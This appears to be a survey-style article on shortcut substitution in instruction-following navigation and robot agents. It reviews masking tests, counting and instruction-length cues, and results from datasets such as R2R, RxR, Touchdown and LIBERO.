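# Shortcut substitution after grounding remedies in instruction-following agents

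## What is a grounding remedy, and what would count as swapping one shortcut for another?

An instruction-following agent is a program that acts on a sentence in ordinary language by moving through a building or a city or by moving a robot's arm. Given the route instruction "walk past the sofa, turn left, stop at the second door", a person finds the sofa, uses it to judge where to turn left, and then counts doors. Researchers call this grounding, which means connecting a word to the thing it names in the current surroundings and acting on that connection. An agent can reach the right door without grounding the words in the instruction.

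The agent might use only the direction words, going forward and taking the first opening on the left. If the corridor has just one such opening, the agent doesn't need the sofa to find it. It might use only the count and stop at the second doorway of whatever corridor it is in. It might also use the instruction's length. This instruction has eleven words, and if short instructions went with short routes in training, the agent can stop after a few moves. Or it can ignore the instruction and walk a route of the usual shape, say five steps away from the start.

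Each of these is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right action in training but fails when its link with the task is broken. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines shortcuts formally in terms of the relevant features, which are the ones the designer intends the model to use for a given task. A correlation between any other feature and the right answer is spurious, and a shortcut appears when the model bases its decision on that correlation. In the survey's example, a classifier that should tell waterbirds from landbirds by the bird uses the water in the background instead. Whether a feature is relevant therefore depends on the task. A route-following agent should use the word "left", which becomes a shortcut only when the agent uses it instead of the sofa and the door.

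### The agents and how they learn

In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), an agent follows written directions through photographed or simulated places. The place is usually a network of panoramic photographs, and each move takes the agent from one photograph to a neighbouring one. Hahn, Raj and Rehg (2023), in *Which way is 'right'?*, distinguish two designs. A step-by-step agent chooses one move at a time until it chooses to stop. A path-ranking agent scores up to 30 complete candidate routes against the instruction and takes the best. Hahn and colleagues suspect that seeing the whole route before deciding lets the ranking agent match nouns to pictures and ignore the rest of the instruction.

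The other kind of agent is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model. It turns camera images and an instruction into movements of an arm and gripper.

Both kinds learn largely by imitation. A step-by-step agent trains on instructions paired with routes, and training makes the demonstrated next move more probable. The demonstrations don't have to come from a person. Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, used a shortest-path calculation to find the correct move at every point. They tried both teacher forcing, which keeps the agent on the demonstrated route throughout training, and student forcing, in which the agent follows its own sampled moves and learns the correct next move from wherever it ends up. Path-ranking agents learn to score the demonstrated route above the other candidates. Robot policies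 commonly learn by behavioural cloning, which fits the policy to movements recorded while a human operated the robot. In all these cases, an agent that reproduces the demonstration by counting doors satisfies the training objective just as well as one that reproduces it by finding the sofa.

### The datasets and the scores

Anderson and colleagues' Room-to-Room (R2R) dataset has 21,567 English instructions for routes through 90 scanned buildings. Every route is the shortest path between its endpoints and takes four to six steps. An agent succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the goal, whatever route it took. Agents are usually tested in buildings that were absent from training.

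Those regular routes help even an agent that doesn't read the instructions. Anderson and colleagues built a walker that turns in a random direction and takes five steps forward, and it succeeded on 13.2% of test instructions. Their first trained agent succeeded on 20.4%, and people on 86.4%. In *Rethinking the Spatial Route Prior in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhou, Liu and Mu (2021) calculated how much the shortest-path rule narrows the problem. With about 4.1 neighbours at each point, four to six free moves give between 283 and 4,750 possible routes. An agent that has the map and can count on a shortest path only has to choose among a building's roughly 117 endpoints.

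Room-Across-Room (RxR; Ku, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) partly addresses this. It contains 126,000 instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu for longer and more varied indoor routes, 44.5% of which are not the shortest way to the goal. Ku and colleagues feared that agents could otherwise do well while mostly ignoring the language. Zhou and colleagues object that the shortest-path habit is a natural property of giving directions, since people tend to send others the quick way. That is a fair defence if the aim is to get the agent to its destination, but the regularity is still a shortcut in a test of whether the agent connected words to things.

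Two datasets move the task outdoors, to the streets of Manhattan. In Touchdown, Chen, Suhr and colleagues (2018) paired 9,326 routes, about 35 photographs long on average, with instructions that often require counting, such as going past the next two traffic lights. An agent that always moves forward completes 0.0% of the test routes, so the simplest strategy that ignores the instructions works far less well here than in R2R. The second dataset, map2seq, has 7,672 instructions from *Generating Landmark Navigation Instructions from Maps as a Graph-to-Text Problem* (Schumann and Riezler, 2020). The instruction writers saw only a map with landmarks and no street names, and other people then tested the directions in Street View. *Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas* (Schumann and Riezler, 2022) turned map2seq into a task for agents and noted that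 its shortest-path routes make it easier, because fewer directions are reasonable at each junction. Both outdoor tasks are scored by task completion, which requires the agent to stop at the goal photograph or one next to it.

LIBERO, a simulated set of 130 tasks, is the common benchmark for robot arms. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) designed it to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, and supplied 50 human demonstrations of each task. The simulator counts a success when certain conditions hold at the end, such as the ketchup being in the basket. Three suites of ten tasks each vary the spatial arrangement, the object or the goal, and a fourth mixes these. The commands are short and fixed, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", from the task list in *TGRPO* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning a VLA.

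A policy can pass much of LIBERO without finding the object the instruction names. *AxisGuide* (2026) maps the spatial suite's demonstrations and shows the target bowl near one typical region for each task. A policy could learn that region instead of the robust spatial reasoning that *Libra-VLA* (2026) says the suite requires. The goal suite looks stricter, because all ten tasks share the same objects in the same places and the scene alone cannot identify the task. But the instruction could still act as a label that triggers one of ten memorised movements. Liu and colleagues found that encoding the full task description helped their policies no more than encoding a bare task number. This shows that success on LIBERO need not depend much on what the words mean, though their policies were small networks learning tasks in sequence, so the result does not carry over directly to VLAs.

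### Three families of remedy

A grounding remedy is a change to data, training or inference meant to make an agent ground its instructions. Hahn and colleagues tried one remedy from each of the three main families on the same path-ranking agent, aiming to make it attend to spatial words.

Hard negatives are deliberately mismatched pairs of instruction and route that closely resemble a correct pair, and the model must learn to reject them. For the sofa instruction, an example is a route that passes the sofa and turns right. Hahn and colleagues made theirs by shuffling the order of the images along the correct route. This is meant to teach the agent to check the order of the images against the instruction, but the agent might instead learn to spot shuffled images without reading the instruction.

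An auxiliary loss is an extra training objective added to the main one. In this case, the researchers hid every spatial and directional word in the instruction during ten additional rounds of pretraining and had the model fill them in. The model could see all the route's images, so it could recover a missing "left" from the turn in the route, but it could also guess the word from the neighbouring words.

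The third family, debiasing, changes the data or the representation so that a cue is no longer useful. Hahn and colleagues generated 6,000 instructions that mention almost no objects, such as "Turn right, and walk one meter", so that the agent could no longer rely on nouns. RxR's indirect routes likewise keep an agent from relying on the usual shape of routes. Researchers have also changed the representation, replacing the low-level visual features that tie an agent to its training buildings with more general ones.

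### Measuring reliance

To find out whether an agent depends on a cue, a tester disrupts the cue and watches success fall. A masking test hides one class of words; a swap test replaces words with their opposites, "left" with "right". The raw fall misleads, though, because an instruction full of holes is harder to follow whichever words are missing. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, therefore paired each masking test with a control that hides the same number of words at random. The definition of reliance used from here on follows theirs:

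*reliance on a cue = fall in success when the cue is disrupted − fall in success under an equal random disruption*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent succeeds on 60% of routes, on 25% when the direction words are hidden, and on 50% when the same number of random words are hidden. Success falls by 35 points in the first case and 10 in the second, so the agent's reliance on direction words is 25 points. Subtracting the effect of random masking can change the conclusion. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, one outdoor agent's success fell by 34% when object words were hidden but by 44% when random words were hidden, so the 34% drop doesn't show that the agent depended on objects.

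The control is also flawed because it can hide words that matter to the agent. In Zhu and colleagues' worked example, the five randomly hidden words include "left" and "stop". If an agent relies heavily on direction words, hiding them sharply lowers its performance and makes its use of objects look smaller than it is. Cues that duplicate each other can also mislead the tester. An agent that can use either the count or the length loses little when the tester disrupts only one, so it appears to rely on neither. Disrupting the cues together as well as separately helps. For cues that are not words, the tester needs other methods, such as padding the instruction with words that leave the route unchanged or choosing routes of an unusual shape.

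### Telling substitution from its neighbours

Shortcut substitution means that, after a remedy, an agent relies less on one superficial cue and more on another, while its grounding stays about the same. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) reported a precedent in image classification. It used pictures of cars in which both the background and an added object predicted the type of car, and found that methods which suppressed one shortcut often strengthened another. The study detected this by measuring a separate accuracy gap for each cue, and one more for images where both cues were uncommon. A single robustness score would have hidden the shift from one cue to the other.

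Showing that an agent has swapped one shortcut for another takes at least three measurements, each made before and after the remedy: reliance on the old cue, reliance on the new cue, and grounding. The grounding test must be one that an agent cannot pass by using a shortcut. One way is to use pairs of instructions that differ in a single object word, such as "stop at the door by the sofa" and "stop at the door by the piano", and to place the furniture where it never appeared in training. Direction words, count and length are identical within a pair, so an agent that relies on those alone will stop at the same door both times. The score is therefore the percentage of pairs in which the agent gets both instructions right.

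The numbers in the table are invented. The agent's ordinary success rate is 60% in every row, its old cue is direction words, and the candidate new cue is the count.

| | Reliance on direction words (points) | Reliance on the count (points) | Grounding (% of pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the remedy | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| After: substitution | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| After: added reliance on a second cue | 25 | 25 | 10 |
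| After: real grounding | 10 | 5 | 35 |
| After: no change | 24 | 6 | 10 |

Reliance on direction words drops sharply in both substitution and real grounding, so a researcher who measured only the first column would count both as successes. Measuring only the second column would not distinguish substitution from added reliance. The grounding column shows whether the remedy achieved its purpose. A remedy can do so without reducing reliance on direction words, because an agent that has found the sofa still needs to know which way to turn.

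Actual results will be messier. Grounding and the new cue may rise together, in which case the remedy has partly worked. Or the old cue may fall while grounding and the new cue stay the same. If ordinary success also holds up, the most likely explanation is an unmeasured cue, and the finding stays open until someone measures it. Ordinary success can also change with the remedy, and then measuring a fall in percentage points may give a different answer from measuring it as a share of the starting rate.

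A test of a finished agent cannot by itself show substitution, because it gives only one row of the table. If an agent's reliance is 5 points on direction words and 25 on the count, a remedy may have shifted it from the words to the count, or it may have relied on the count all along. Zhu and colleagues tested agents that other teams had already trained, so their results describe what those agents rely on but not how they came to rely on it. To attribute a change to a remedy, a researcher has to train the same agent with and without it, under otherwise equal conditions. Published scores are a poor baseline for this comparison. When Hahn and colleagues retrained their base model to the original specification, its success rate was 3.36 percentage points below the published one, a gap they attributed to different hardware and drivers. Results also vary by chance between training runs, so Schumann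 and Riezler averaged each of their outdoor results over ten runs with different random seeds.

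## Which words do trained navigation agents use?

The main studies of this question date from 2021 to 2023, before developers began to build navigation agents on large vision-language models. In the broadest one, Zhu and colleagues tested nine agents, four trained on R2R, two on the English part of RxR and three on Touchdown. They replaced either the object words or the direction words in the test instructions with mask markers, one per word. The object words were all the nouns and proper nouns found by a part-of-speech tagger, so "hallway" and "middle" counted as well as "sofa". The direction words were left, right, back, front, forward and stop.

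The table shows each agent's loss as a share of its ordinary score, with the loss under the equal random masking in brackets. A Transformer is a network that compares all the words of an instruction with one another at once. The other agents use older recurrent networks, which read the words in order.

| Agent | Dataset | Transformer? | Score with full instruction (%) | Loss without object words (control) | Loss without direction words (control) |
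|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop | R2R | no | 49.8 | 36% (31%) | 23% (11%) |
| FAST | R2R | no | 63.9 | 38% (26%) | 23% (12%) |
| VLN↻BERT | R2R | yes | 53.3 | 21% (8%) | 15% (4%) |
| PREVALENT | R2R | yes | 57.1 | 20% (8%) | 11% (3%) |
| CLIP-ViL | RxR | no | 40.2 | 48% (35%) | 39% (14%) |
| HAMT | RxR | yes | 52.5 | 32% (23%) | 28% (9%) |
| RCONCAT | Touchdown | no | 11.8 | 34% (44%) | 73% (22%) |
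| ARC | Touchdown | no | 15.2 | 36% (55%) | 90% (23%) |
| VLN-Transformer | Touchdown | yes | 16.1 | 6% (15%) | 45% (8%) |

The agents navigating the streets of Manhattan depended heavily on direction words. Hiding these words cut the share of routes ARC completed from 15.2% to about 1.5%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that ARC's separate mechanism for deciding when to stop contributed to the drop, and "stop" is one of the hidden words.

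Hiding object words hurt outdoor agents less than hiding random words did, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that these agents understand objects poorly. This conclusion is best supported for VLN-Transformer, which lost only 6% of its score when every noun was hidden. RCONCAT and ARC lost about a third of theirs, and random masking hurt them more partly because it also hid some direction words. A control that spared the direction words would show whether these two agents used the nouns at all. The test is also limited because the best of the three agents completes only one route in six, and masking can only detect words that help on routes an agent already completes.

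Indoors, both object words and direction words mattered. With the control subtracted, the R2R agents lost 5% to 13% of their scores without object words and 8% to 12% without direction words. On RxR, the losses were 9% to 13% for object words and 19% to 25% for direction words. Although the two losses were similar on R2R, an average instruction there has about six object words and only two direction words, so each direction word counted for about twice as much as each object word, or more.

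### Hiding the objects themselves

An agent can use the word "sofa" without finding a sofa. It might infer from the word that the route runs through a living room, or use it to track how far through the instruction it has come. To test whether agents match object words to what they see, Zhu and colleagues masked objects in the indoor panoramas by filling each object's bounding box with the average colour around it. They did this once for the objects mentioned in the instruction and once, as a control, for an equal number of random objects.

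Removing the mentioned objects lowered the six indoor agents' scores by 5% to 24%. Removing random objects lowered them by 3% to 20%, and for any single agent the two drops differed by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Without the mentioned objects, every R2R agent still succeeded on more than 44% of the routes, and both RxR agents on more than 32%. Hiding the nouns in the instruction lowered every agent's score more than removing the mentioned objects did. These results are hard to reconcile with an agent that reads "sofa" and then looks for one, so Zhu and colleagues doubt that the agents reliably match words to objects.

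Two weaknesses in the test could make the difference look too small. First, an RxR panorama shows about 35 objects, 12 of which the instruction mentions, so a random draw of 12 would include about four of the mentioned ones. This overlap can't explain the R2R results, because those instructions mention only about five of the 35 objects and the differences are mostly just as small. Second, in both datasets, many nouns name places, such as a hallway or a kitchen, and a kitchen with its furniture painted over is still recognisable as a room of some kind in a certain position.

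The agents did use what they saw. Painting over every object in view lowered their scores by 30% to 67%. Distant objects seem to have mattered more than near ones, since painting over only objects within 3 metres did slightly less harm than painting over the same number at any distance. Mirroring some of the panoramas, so that left became right, lowered scores by 30% to 59%, as one would expect if agents respond to the word "left" by heading towards the left side of the picture. The evidence that agents link words to their surroundings is therefore much better for directions than for objects.

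One of Zhu and colleagues' results does suggest that agents use object words. When they replaced the nouns with random other nouns, such as "football" for "door", the Transformer agents on all three datasets did worse than when the nouns were hidden. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that Transformers align nouns with things in view. That may be right, but a wrong noun can also mislead an agent that never looks for the object. If "bed" usually came near the end of instructions in training, a "bed" placed earlier could make the agent stop too soon.

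### Hiding the words during training as well

Schumann and Riezler ran the masking test with their own outdoor agent on Touchdown, but hid words in training as well as in testing, increasing the share of hidden words step by step. Hiding object words hardly changed task completion. Hiding direction words lowered it significantly, but it stayed high, whereas ARC's had fallen nearly to zero in Zhu and colleagues' test. Schumann and Riezler believe that their agent learned to infer the missing directions from repetitions in the instruction and from nearby words.

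For example, hiding "left" in "go straight to the lights and turn left" still leaves "straight" and "turn", neither of which is on Zhu and colleagues' list of direction words. An agent could infer from these words that a turn is coming, which leaves two options, or just one if the side street runs only one way from the junction. Training in which "left" is always visible doesn't require an agent to learn such inferences, and the agent can't learn them during the test.

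Masking words only at test time shows which words a trained agent uses. It also gives the agent text unlike its training text, which the random control is meant to account for. Masking the words in training as well produces a new agent and shows whether it can reach the same score with the remaining information. For direction words in outdoor navigation, the score fell a lot with test-only masking and much less after retraining. So the agents used these words but could have got much of the same information elsewhere.

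Masking object words barely lowered the score of Schumann and Riezler's agent, even though the unmasked version had every chance to learn from them. Nouns may well be indispensable on the many routes where the agent fails. It completed 29.1% of Touchdown routes on familiar streets and 14.9% in a part of the city it had not trained in, while people complete 92%, as Zhu and colleagues note.

The retraining experiment also comes close to a test of shortcut substitution, although Schumann and Riezler didn't intend it as a remedy. They removed a cue that outdoor agents depend on, and the agent found a replacement. The replacement may have been the phrasing around the gap, which is another textual cue, or the landmark in "turn so that the park is beside you", which would mean the agent began to use objects. Hiding both classes of words together in training would help to distinguish these explanations,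 but they hid one class at a time.

### Testing one decision at a time

Masking tests score the whole route, and one early mistake can ruin the rest of it, so the final score may misstate how much a word mattered. Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023) raised this objection in *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents* and tested single decisions instead. They cut RxR routes short, led the agent along the correct path to that point, and added one sentence to the instruction, such as "Turn left and walk forward" or "Walk towards the fireplace". They compared the agent's probabilities for its next move with and without that sentence, using only places where the agent could either follow the added sentence or do something else.

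The main agent tested was HAMT, which also appears in the table above. When told to turn left, it put 38 percentage points more probability on moves to the left. The increase was 44 points for right and 16 for forward. For instructions to turn around, it was 16 points when the agent then had to walk straight on, and 43 or 48 when it had to bear to one side.

Naming an object had a much smaller effect than naming a direction. In 839 trials, the object was visible and at most 3 metres away, and the agent could make a move within 15 degrees of its direction. Adding a sentence that named the object raised the probability of such a move by about 7 percentage points. Part of this gain may be unrelated to the object, because the sentence also reduced the probability of stopping from 65% to 37%, which made the agent more likely to move in any direction. The direction sentences also reduced stopping,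 from about 65% to 19%, but most of that decrease was matched by an increase in moves in the named direction.

Naming a room that began at a neighbouring panorama brought the agent about a quarter of a metre closer to it, on average, than saying nothing. The effect was weak or absent for rooms several moves away. Finding those distant rooms was a harder test than the ones in RxR, where instructions usually describe every step.

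Yang and colleagues trace part of this pattern to the training routes, where 34% of the moves go nearly straight ahead. The agent assigned some probability to going forward even when told to turn. In the object trials, its errors were distributed much like those of a simple baseline that prefers to go straight, which suggests that an agent unsure where the fireplace is may just keep going forward. Yang and colleagues conclude that biases from training have lasting effects on behaviour. The habit persists in finished agents tested in new buildings, but the study did not test whether it would survive a remedy, because the agents were not retrained.

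The choice of objects may partly explain why HAMT loses 9% of its score, net of the control, when nouns are hidden, yet barely responds to "walk towards the chair". Yang and colleagues' most common targets were chairs, tables and pictures. They left out doors, windows, railings and similar fixtures because it is often unclear which one an instruction refers to. Zhu and colleagues hid every noun, including the doors and hallways that define a route. HAMT could be using those words while paying little attention to furniture.

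### Architecture, visual features or dataset?

The loss from hiding direction words differed most clearly by dataset. Net of the control, it was 8% to 12% on R2R, 19% to 25% on RxR and 37% to 67% on Touchdown. These ranges don't overlap, although each dataset has at least one Transformer and one recurrent agent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the two indoor datasets, R2R and RxR, differ because R2R's shortest-path routes let an agent get by with heading for a likely goal, while RxR's indirect routes make it depend on being told where to turn.

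But the agents' visual features also differed between datasets. The R2R agents used features from ResNet-152, a large image-recognition network, and the Touchdown agents used features from the much smaller ResNet-18. The RxR agents used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Zhu and colleagues think ResNet-18 may be too weak for busy streets, which would explain why the outdoor agents used the nouns so little.

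The pattern changed little when researchers gave the same agent different visual features. On R2R, Zhu and colleagues found that CLIP features raised EnvDrop's success rate from 49.8% to 56.4%, but with either set of features the agent lost 34% of its score when all objects were removed from view. On RxR, Yang and colleagues measured the average probability that the same two versions gave to correct moves. With CLIP, it rose from 27.1% to 27.5% for turns, 11.1% to 12.8% for objects and 23.6% to 26.8% for rooms. Yang and colleagues suspect that CLIP improves what the agent recognises but not how it acts on it.

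In outdoor navigation, Schumann and Riezler replaced low-level features from ResNet-18 with high-level features from a larger network, ResNet-50. In unfamiliar parts of the city, Touchdown completion was 14.9% with ResNet-18, 8.8% with ResNet-50 and 9.5% with no images. On map2seq, an agent without images that knew how many streets met at each junction did as well as the one with ResNet-18 features (30.5% against 30.3%). An agent without images cannot ground nouns in them, so the task must allow considerable success without grounding, and weak features are at most part of the explanation.

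Images did help with the first step of a Touchdown route. The agent starts facing a random direction and must turn, for example until some scaffolding is on its right. When tested on this step alone in unfamiliar streets, it was correct 84.1% of the time with ResNet-18 features and 60.5% without images. But hiding the nouns in the instructions did not noticeably lower its overall score, which suggests that it wasn't matching the word "scaffolding" to the image. It may instead have learned to recognise the usual starting view down a street.

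Comparisons between architectures are harder to interpret because random masking affects them differently. It lowered the two Transformers' scores on R2R by 8%, compared with 31% and 26% for the recurrent agents. Many Transformers start from language models that learned by filling in masked words, so a mask marker probably disturbs them less. After subtracting the effect of random masking, the two kinds of agent on R2R depend on direction words to about the same degree.

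HAMT was the most successful of Yang and colleagues' agents on RxR as a whole, and it followed turning instructions better than the recurrent agents. It put 43.7% of its probability on correct moves, against 27.5% for EnvDrop with CLIP features. It had no advantage on objects, at 12.0% against 12.8%. The recurrent agents responded to plain "left" and "right" almost as strongly as HAMT did, but they fell behind on instructions such as "turn around and go to your left", where they often carried out only the second half. HAMT differed from them in training as well as architecture. Its extra training tasks included predicting the angle of the next move and the relative position of two views, and Yang and colleagues suspect that these tasks helped.

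All these agents choose one move at a time. The path-ranking agent that Hahn and colleagues studied shows the opposite preference, relying on nouns and largely ignoring direction words, so an agent's design can strongly affect which words it relies on.

### Tests of newer agents

Developers now build most leading navigation agents on large vision-language models. Nobody appears to have repeated Zhu and colleagues' comparison of object and direction words on these agents, but several 2026 studies change or remove words in other ways, mostly in simulators where the agent moves by small steps and rotations instead of jumping between photographs.

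In *NavTrust*, Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) masked words in RxR instructions. With half of the words masked, success fell by 12% for NaVid and 21% for Uni-NaVid, both built on large pretrained models, and by 28% for ETPNav, which has a smaller language encoder. With every word masked, all three wandered almost at random. These agents need their instructions, but the test doesn't distinguish the effect of masking nouns from that of masking direction words.

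Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, tested whether the right part of an instruction drives each move. They deleted one, three or five words at a time and measured how much the predicted movement changed. Human annotators had marked the phrase that mattered for the next decision. The most influential word lay inside that phrase 51% of the time for CorrectNav, the best of four agents, and 34% for NaVILA, the worst. The agents were about as sensitive to parts of the picture that people judged irrelevant as to the relevant parts. They mention shortcuts, overfitting and training data that vary too little as possible causes. The marked phrases mix the two classes of words, as in "go down the stairs and turn right", so the results cannot show which class the agents rely on more.

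*What Should a Navigator Remember?* (2026) tests a zero-shot agent, meaning one with no navigation training, by reversing the first turn direction in 82 episodes. It includes no matching test for object words.

In *NavBind*, Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026) present the most careful of the new designs. They found 3,252 places where two recorded routes share a stretch and then split, and joined the instructions so that both versions describe the same path up to the fork and different branches after it. The agent's position and history stay fixed while the instruction changes. Because each branch has a known correct sequence of moves, the test can distinguish an agent that follows the new instruction from one that is only confused by it.

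The four agents tested differed greatly in how much they used the instruction at a fork, and their success rates did not reflect this. An agent can therefore score high on the benchmark while making very little use of the instruction at a fork. Uni-NaVid had the highest reported success rate on RxR, 56.1%, but in 86% of the cases it made the same moves whichever branch the instruction described. Both correct sequences became likelier under their own instructions in only 29% of cases, where chance would give about 25%. StreamVLN, with a success rate of 54.4%, made the same moves in 32% of cases, and both correct sequences became likelier under their own instructions in 80%.

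StreamVLN responded most strongly where one branch required a left turn and the other a right turn. It made the same moves under both instructions in 27% of those cases, compared with 33% to 37% where the choice was between turning and going forward. This is consistent with the agent relying on the words "left" and "right". But the two instructions usually name different landmarks too, and Sun and colleagues sorted the forks by the moves required, not the words used, so the landmarks may have contributed.

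The trained drone navigators in *Reaching Is Not Finding* (2026) fly to the landmarks named in an instruction and ignore the target described near them, a counterexample to the idea that trained agents neglect landmarks. When the instruction asked for a different kind of object beside the same landmarks, three of the four navigators stopped in the same place in most episodes, and the fourth's stopping point shifted by a median of only 4 metres. An untrained rule that flies to the midpoint of the named landmarks succeeded on 40.2% of the test routes, more than any trained navigator. The navigators' training signals rewarded getting close, and the landmark names were enough for that. Since the landmarks are marked on a map, a navigator may also reach them without recognising anything through its camera.

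## Do agents count, or go by the length of the instruction?

An agent told to "stop at the second door" might rely on the number alone, or it might use the length of the whole instruction to judge how far to walk. A tester can separate the two cues by changing "second" to "third", which alters the count but not the length, and by adding a remark about the wallpaper, which alters only the length.

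### Number words

Zhu and colleagues selected instructions that contain a number between 1 and 20 or an ordinal between 1st and 20th, about 2,000 from RxR and 1,000 from Touchdown. These instructions contain about two such words on average. Zhu and colleagues hid the numbers, replaced them, or hid an equal number of random words as a control. The last three columns show the change in score as a share of the agent's ordinary score.

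| Agent | Dataset | Score with full instruction (%) | Numbers hidden | Numbers replaced | Random words hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViL | RxR | 36.1 | −4% | −3% | −6% |
| HAMT | RxR | 47.4 | −5% | −6% | −3% |
| RCONCAT | Touchdown | 11.8 | +3% | +1% | −5% |
| ARC | Touchdown | 14.2 | −7% | +2% | −4% |
| VLN-Transformer | Touchdown | 16.3 | −3% | −11% | −6% |

HAMT and VLN-Transformer, the two Transformers, did worse with wrong numbers than with hidden ones. Zhu and colleagues infer that these two can reason with numbers to some extent, though in their abstract they call this ability strong. The evidence is thin. VLN-Transformer completes about 160 of the 1,000 routes, so a loss of 11% is about 18 routes. The control also hides words instead of replacing them, so it doesn't measure how much harm any two wrong words would have done. After subtracting the control's effect, hiding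 the numbers lowered no agent's score by more than 3%.

The test is no better as evidence of a count shortcut. An agent that looks for doors and stops at the third needs the word "third", but so does an agent that stops at the third opening without checking that it is a door. Hiding the word would hurt both, so even a large fall in scores would not have shown which kind of agent was being tested. Scores fell only slightly, which suggests that neither habit contributed much to them, though many of the numbers were unnecessary anyway. RxR instructions often use numbers to describe the scene ("there are four chairs"), and in "go through one intersection" the singular noun already shows that the number is one.

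Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested counting directly in *Navigating the Nuances*. They placed agents in corridors with several doors and told them to turn into the first, second, third or a later room on the left or right. Seven agents trained on R2R succeeded in 22% to 29% of the 78 cases. An agent that entered a random room off the corridor succeeded in 32%, one that chose a random room on the correct side in 41%, and people in 89%. Two agents built on GPT-4 reached 35% and 39% on a random subset, and agents built on current models may do better.

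The correct room was the first one in 31 of the 78 cases, so always taking the first room on the named side would have been right about 40% of the time. The trained agents were right less often than that. From the weakest to the strongest of the seven agents, success on R2R rose from 21% to 81%, but success on the counting test rose only from 22% to 27%. Wang and colleagues suggest that numbers are rare in the training data and that agents seldom need them to reach the goal. If so, the agents' R2R scores can't come from counting doors.

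### Junctions that an agent can count without seeing them

Counting is much easier when the simulator reports the things to be counted. Schumann and Riezler gave their outdoor agent a junction feature, which is the number of streets leaving its current position, categorized as two, three, four, or more than four. Two means an ordinary stretch of street, and anything higher means a junction. Suppose the instruction is "go through three intersections" and the agent receives 2, 2, 4, 2, 3, 2, 2, 4, 2 as it moves forward. It can count the intersections without any images by tallying the numbers above 2, and it has passed three when the last 2 arrives.

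A second addition, the heading feature, gives the agent the change in its direction since the previous step. The simulator only lets an agent face along a street, so it may turn the agent automatically when it reaches a three-way junction. If that turn was the right turn in the instruction, an agent without this information will turn right again and go wrong.

Schumann and Riezler trained the agent with and without the junction feature and with different kinds of visual input. The table shows the percentage of routes the agent completed in a part of Manhattan where it had not trained. "Segmentation" means the agent received only the share of each view taken up by road, cars, vegetation and other categories.

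| Visual input | map2seq, with junction feature | map2seq, without | Touchdown, with junction feature | Touchdown, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 2.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.3 | 7.1 | 14.9 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 24.6 | 11.0 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Segmentation | 31.1 | 12.1 | 11.0 | 5.5 |

On unfamiliar streets, completion collapsed on both datasets without the junction feature, and Schumann and Riezler conclude that the agent can't reliably find intersections there from any of these visual inputs. The feature mattered far less on familiar streets, where removing it lowered Touchdown completion from 29.1% to 25.5% with ResNet-18 images and hardly changed map2seq completion with ResNet-50 images (46.7% with the feature, 47.5% without). The heading feature added about 7 points on unfamiliar map2seq routes and nothing on Touchdown.

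The collapse shows that the agent depends on knowing where the junctions are, but it doesn't show that the agent counts them. To follow "Turn left at the next intersection," the agent only has to notice one junction. Hiding the number words from this agent would show how much of its success comes from counting, but Schumann and Riezler hid only object and direction words. Zhu and colleagues ran a number test, but on agents without the junction feature.

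The table also shows something close to one cue displacing another. On map2seq, segmentation raised completion from 5.5% to 12.1% when the agent had no junction feature, but by only 0.6 points when it had one. The comparison is sound because the agents differed only in their inputs and each figure is an average over ten training runs. But the junction feature was meant to help agents cope with new streets, and its designers did not offer it as a way to make agents ground their instructions. They also did not measure grounding before and after adding it, so this is not a demonstrated case of shortcut substitution.

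Whether the junction feature is itself a shortcut depends on the task. Schumann and Riezler argue that it gives the agent no privileged information, since an agent could count the exits itself by turning in a full circle. They also concede that it exploits the simulator's network of photographs and would not exist in a continuous environment. For a delivery robot with a street map, it seems a legitimate input. The robot connects the word "intersection" to a real intersection through a map instead of a camera, which meets the definition of grounding used here.

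Counting junctions becomes a shortcut when the instruction refers to a number of something else. Touchdown's writers often count traffic lights, so an agent that counts junctions will go wrong wherever a junction has no lights. The feature also undermines any claim that a high score shows visual understanding. When Schumann and Riezler merged the two datasets, roughly doubling the training instructions, an agent without images still did about as well on map2seq as one with them (33.2% and 33.5%).

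### Why length could work as a cue

Longer routes have more turns and landmarks to describe, so they tend to get longer instructions. R2R instructions average 29 words for about 5 moves, and RxR instructions average 78 words for about 8. An agent that had learned a rate of roughly ten words per move could divide the length of an RxR instruction by ten and stop after that many moves. Schumann and Riezler's agent has the inputs for such a rule, since it encodes the whole instruction and receives the number of steps taken so far.

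Going by the length of the instruction would be nearly useless on R2R, because an agent can stop after five moves without looking at the instruction. Ku and colleagues varied the length of RxR's routes so that agents could not exploit a usual length. That removes one shortcut, but it also makes the length of the instruction worth using, because agents now have a varying route length to predict. If agents switched from counting moves to using instruction length, that would be shortcut substitution caused by a debiasing remedy, but nobody appears to have looked for it.

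Length is a noisy cue to distance, however. For almost the same set of routes, RxR's American writers used 129 words per instruction on average, while its Indian writers of English used 87. Touchdown instructions are about 89 words long and map2seq instructions about 55, although the routes are similar in length. An agent trained on a mixture of writers would have to guess who wrote an instruction before it could infer much about the distance from the number of words.

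### When agents stop

If agents timed their stops, the probability of stopping should depend on how far they had walked or how much text they had received. Yang and colleagues also tested this with their shortened RxR routes, measuring the probability that HAMT would stop at each of 8,221 points. It averaged 65% when the instruction ended at that point and 72% when they added a sentence such as "This is your destination". Both averages stayed fairly constant across route lengths. The agent was much less likely to stop when the instruction described one more move.

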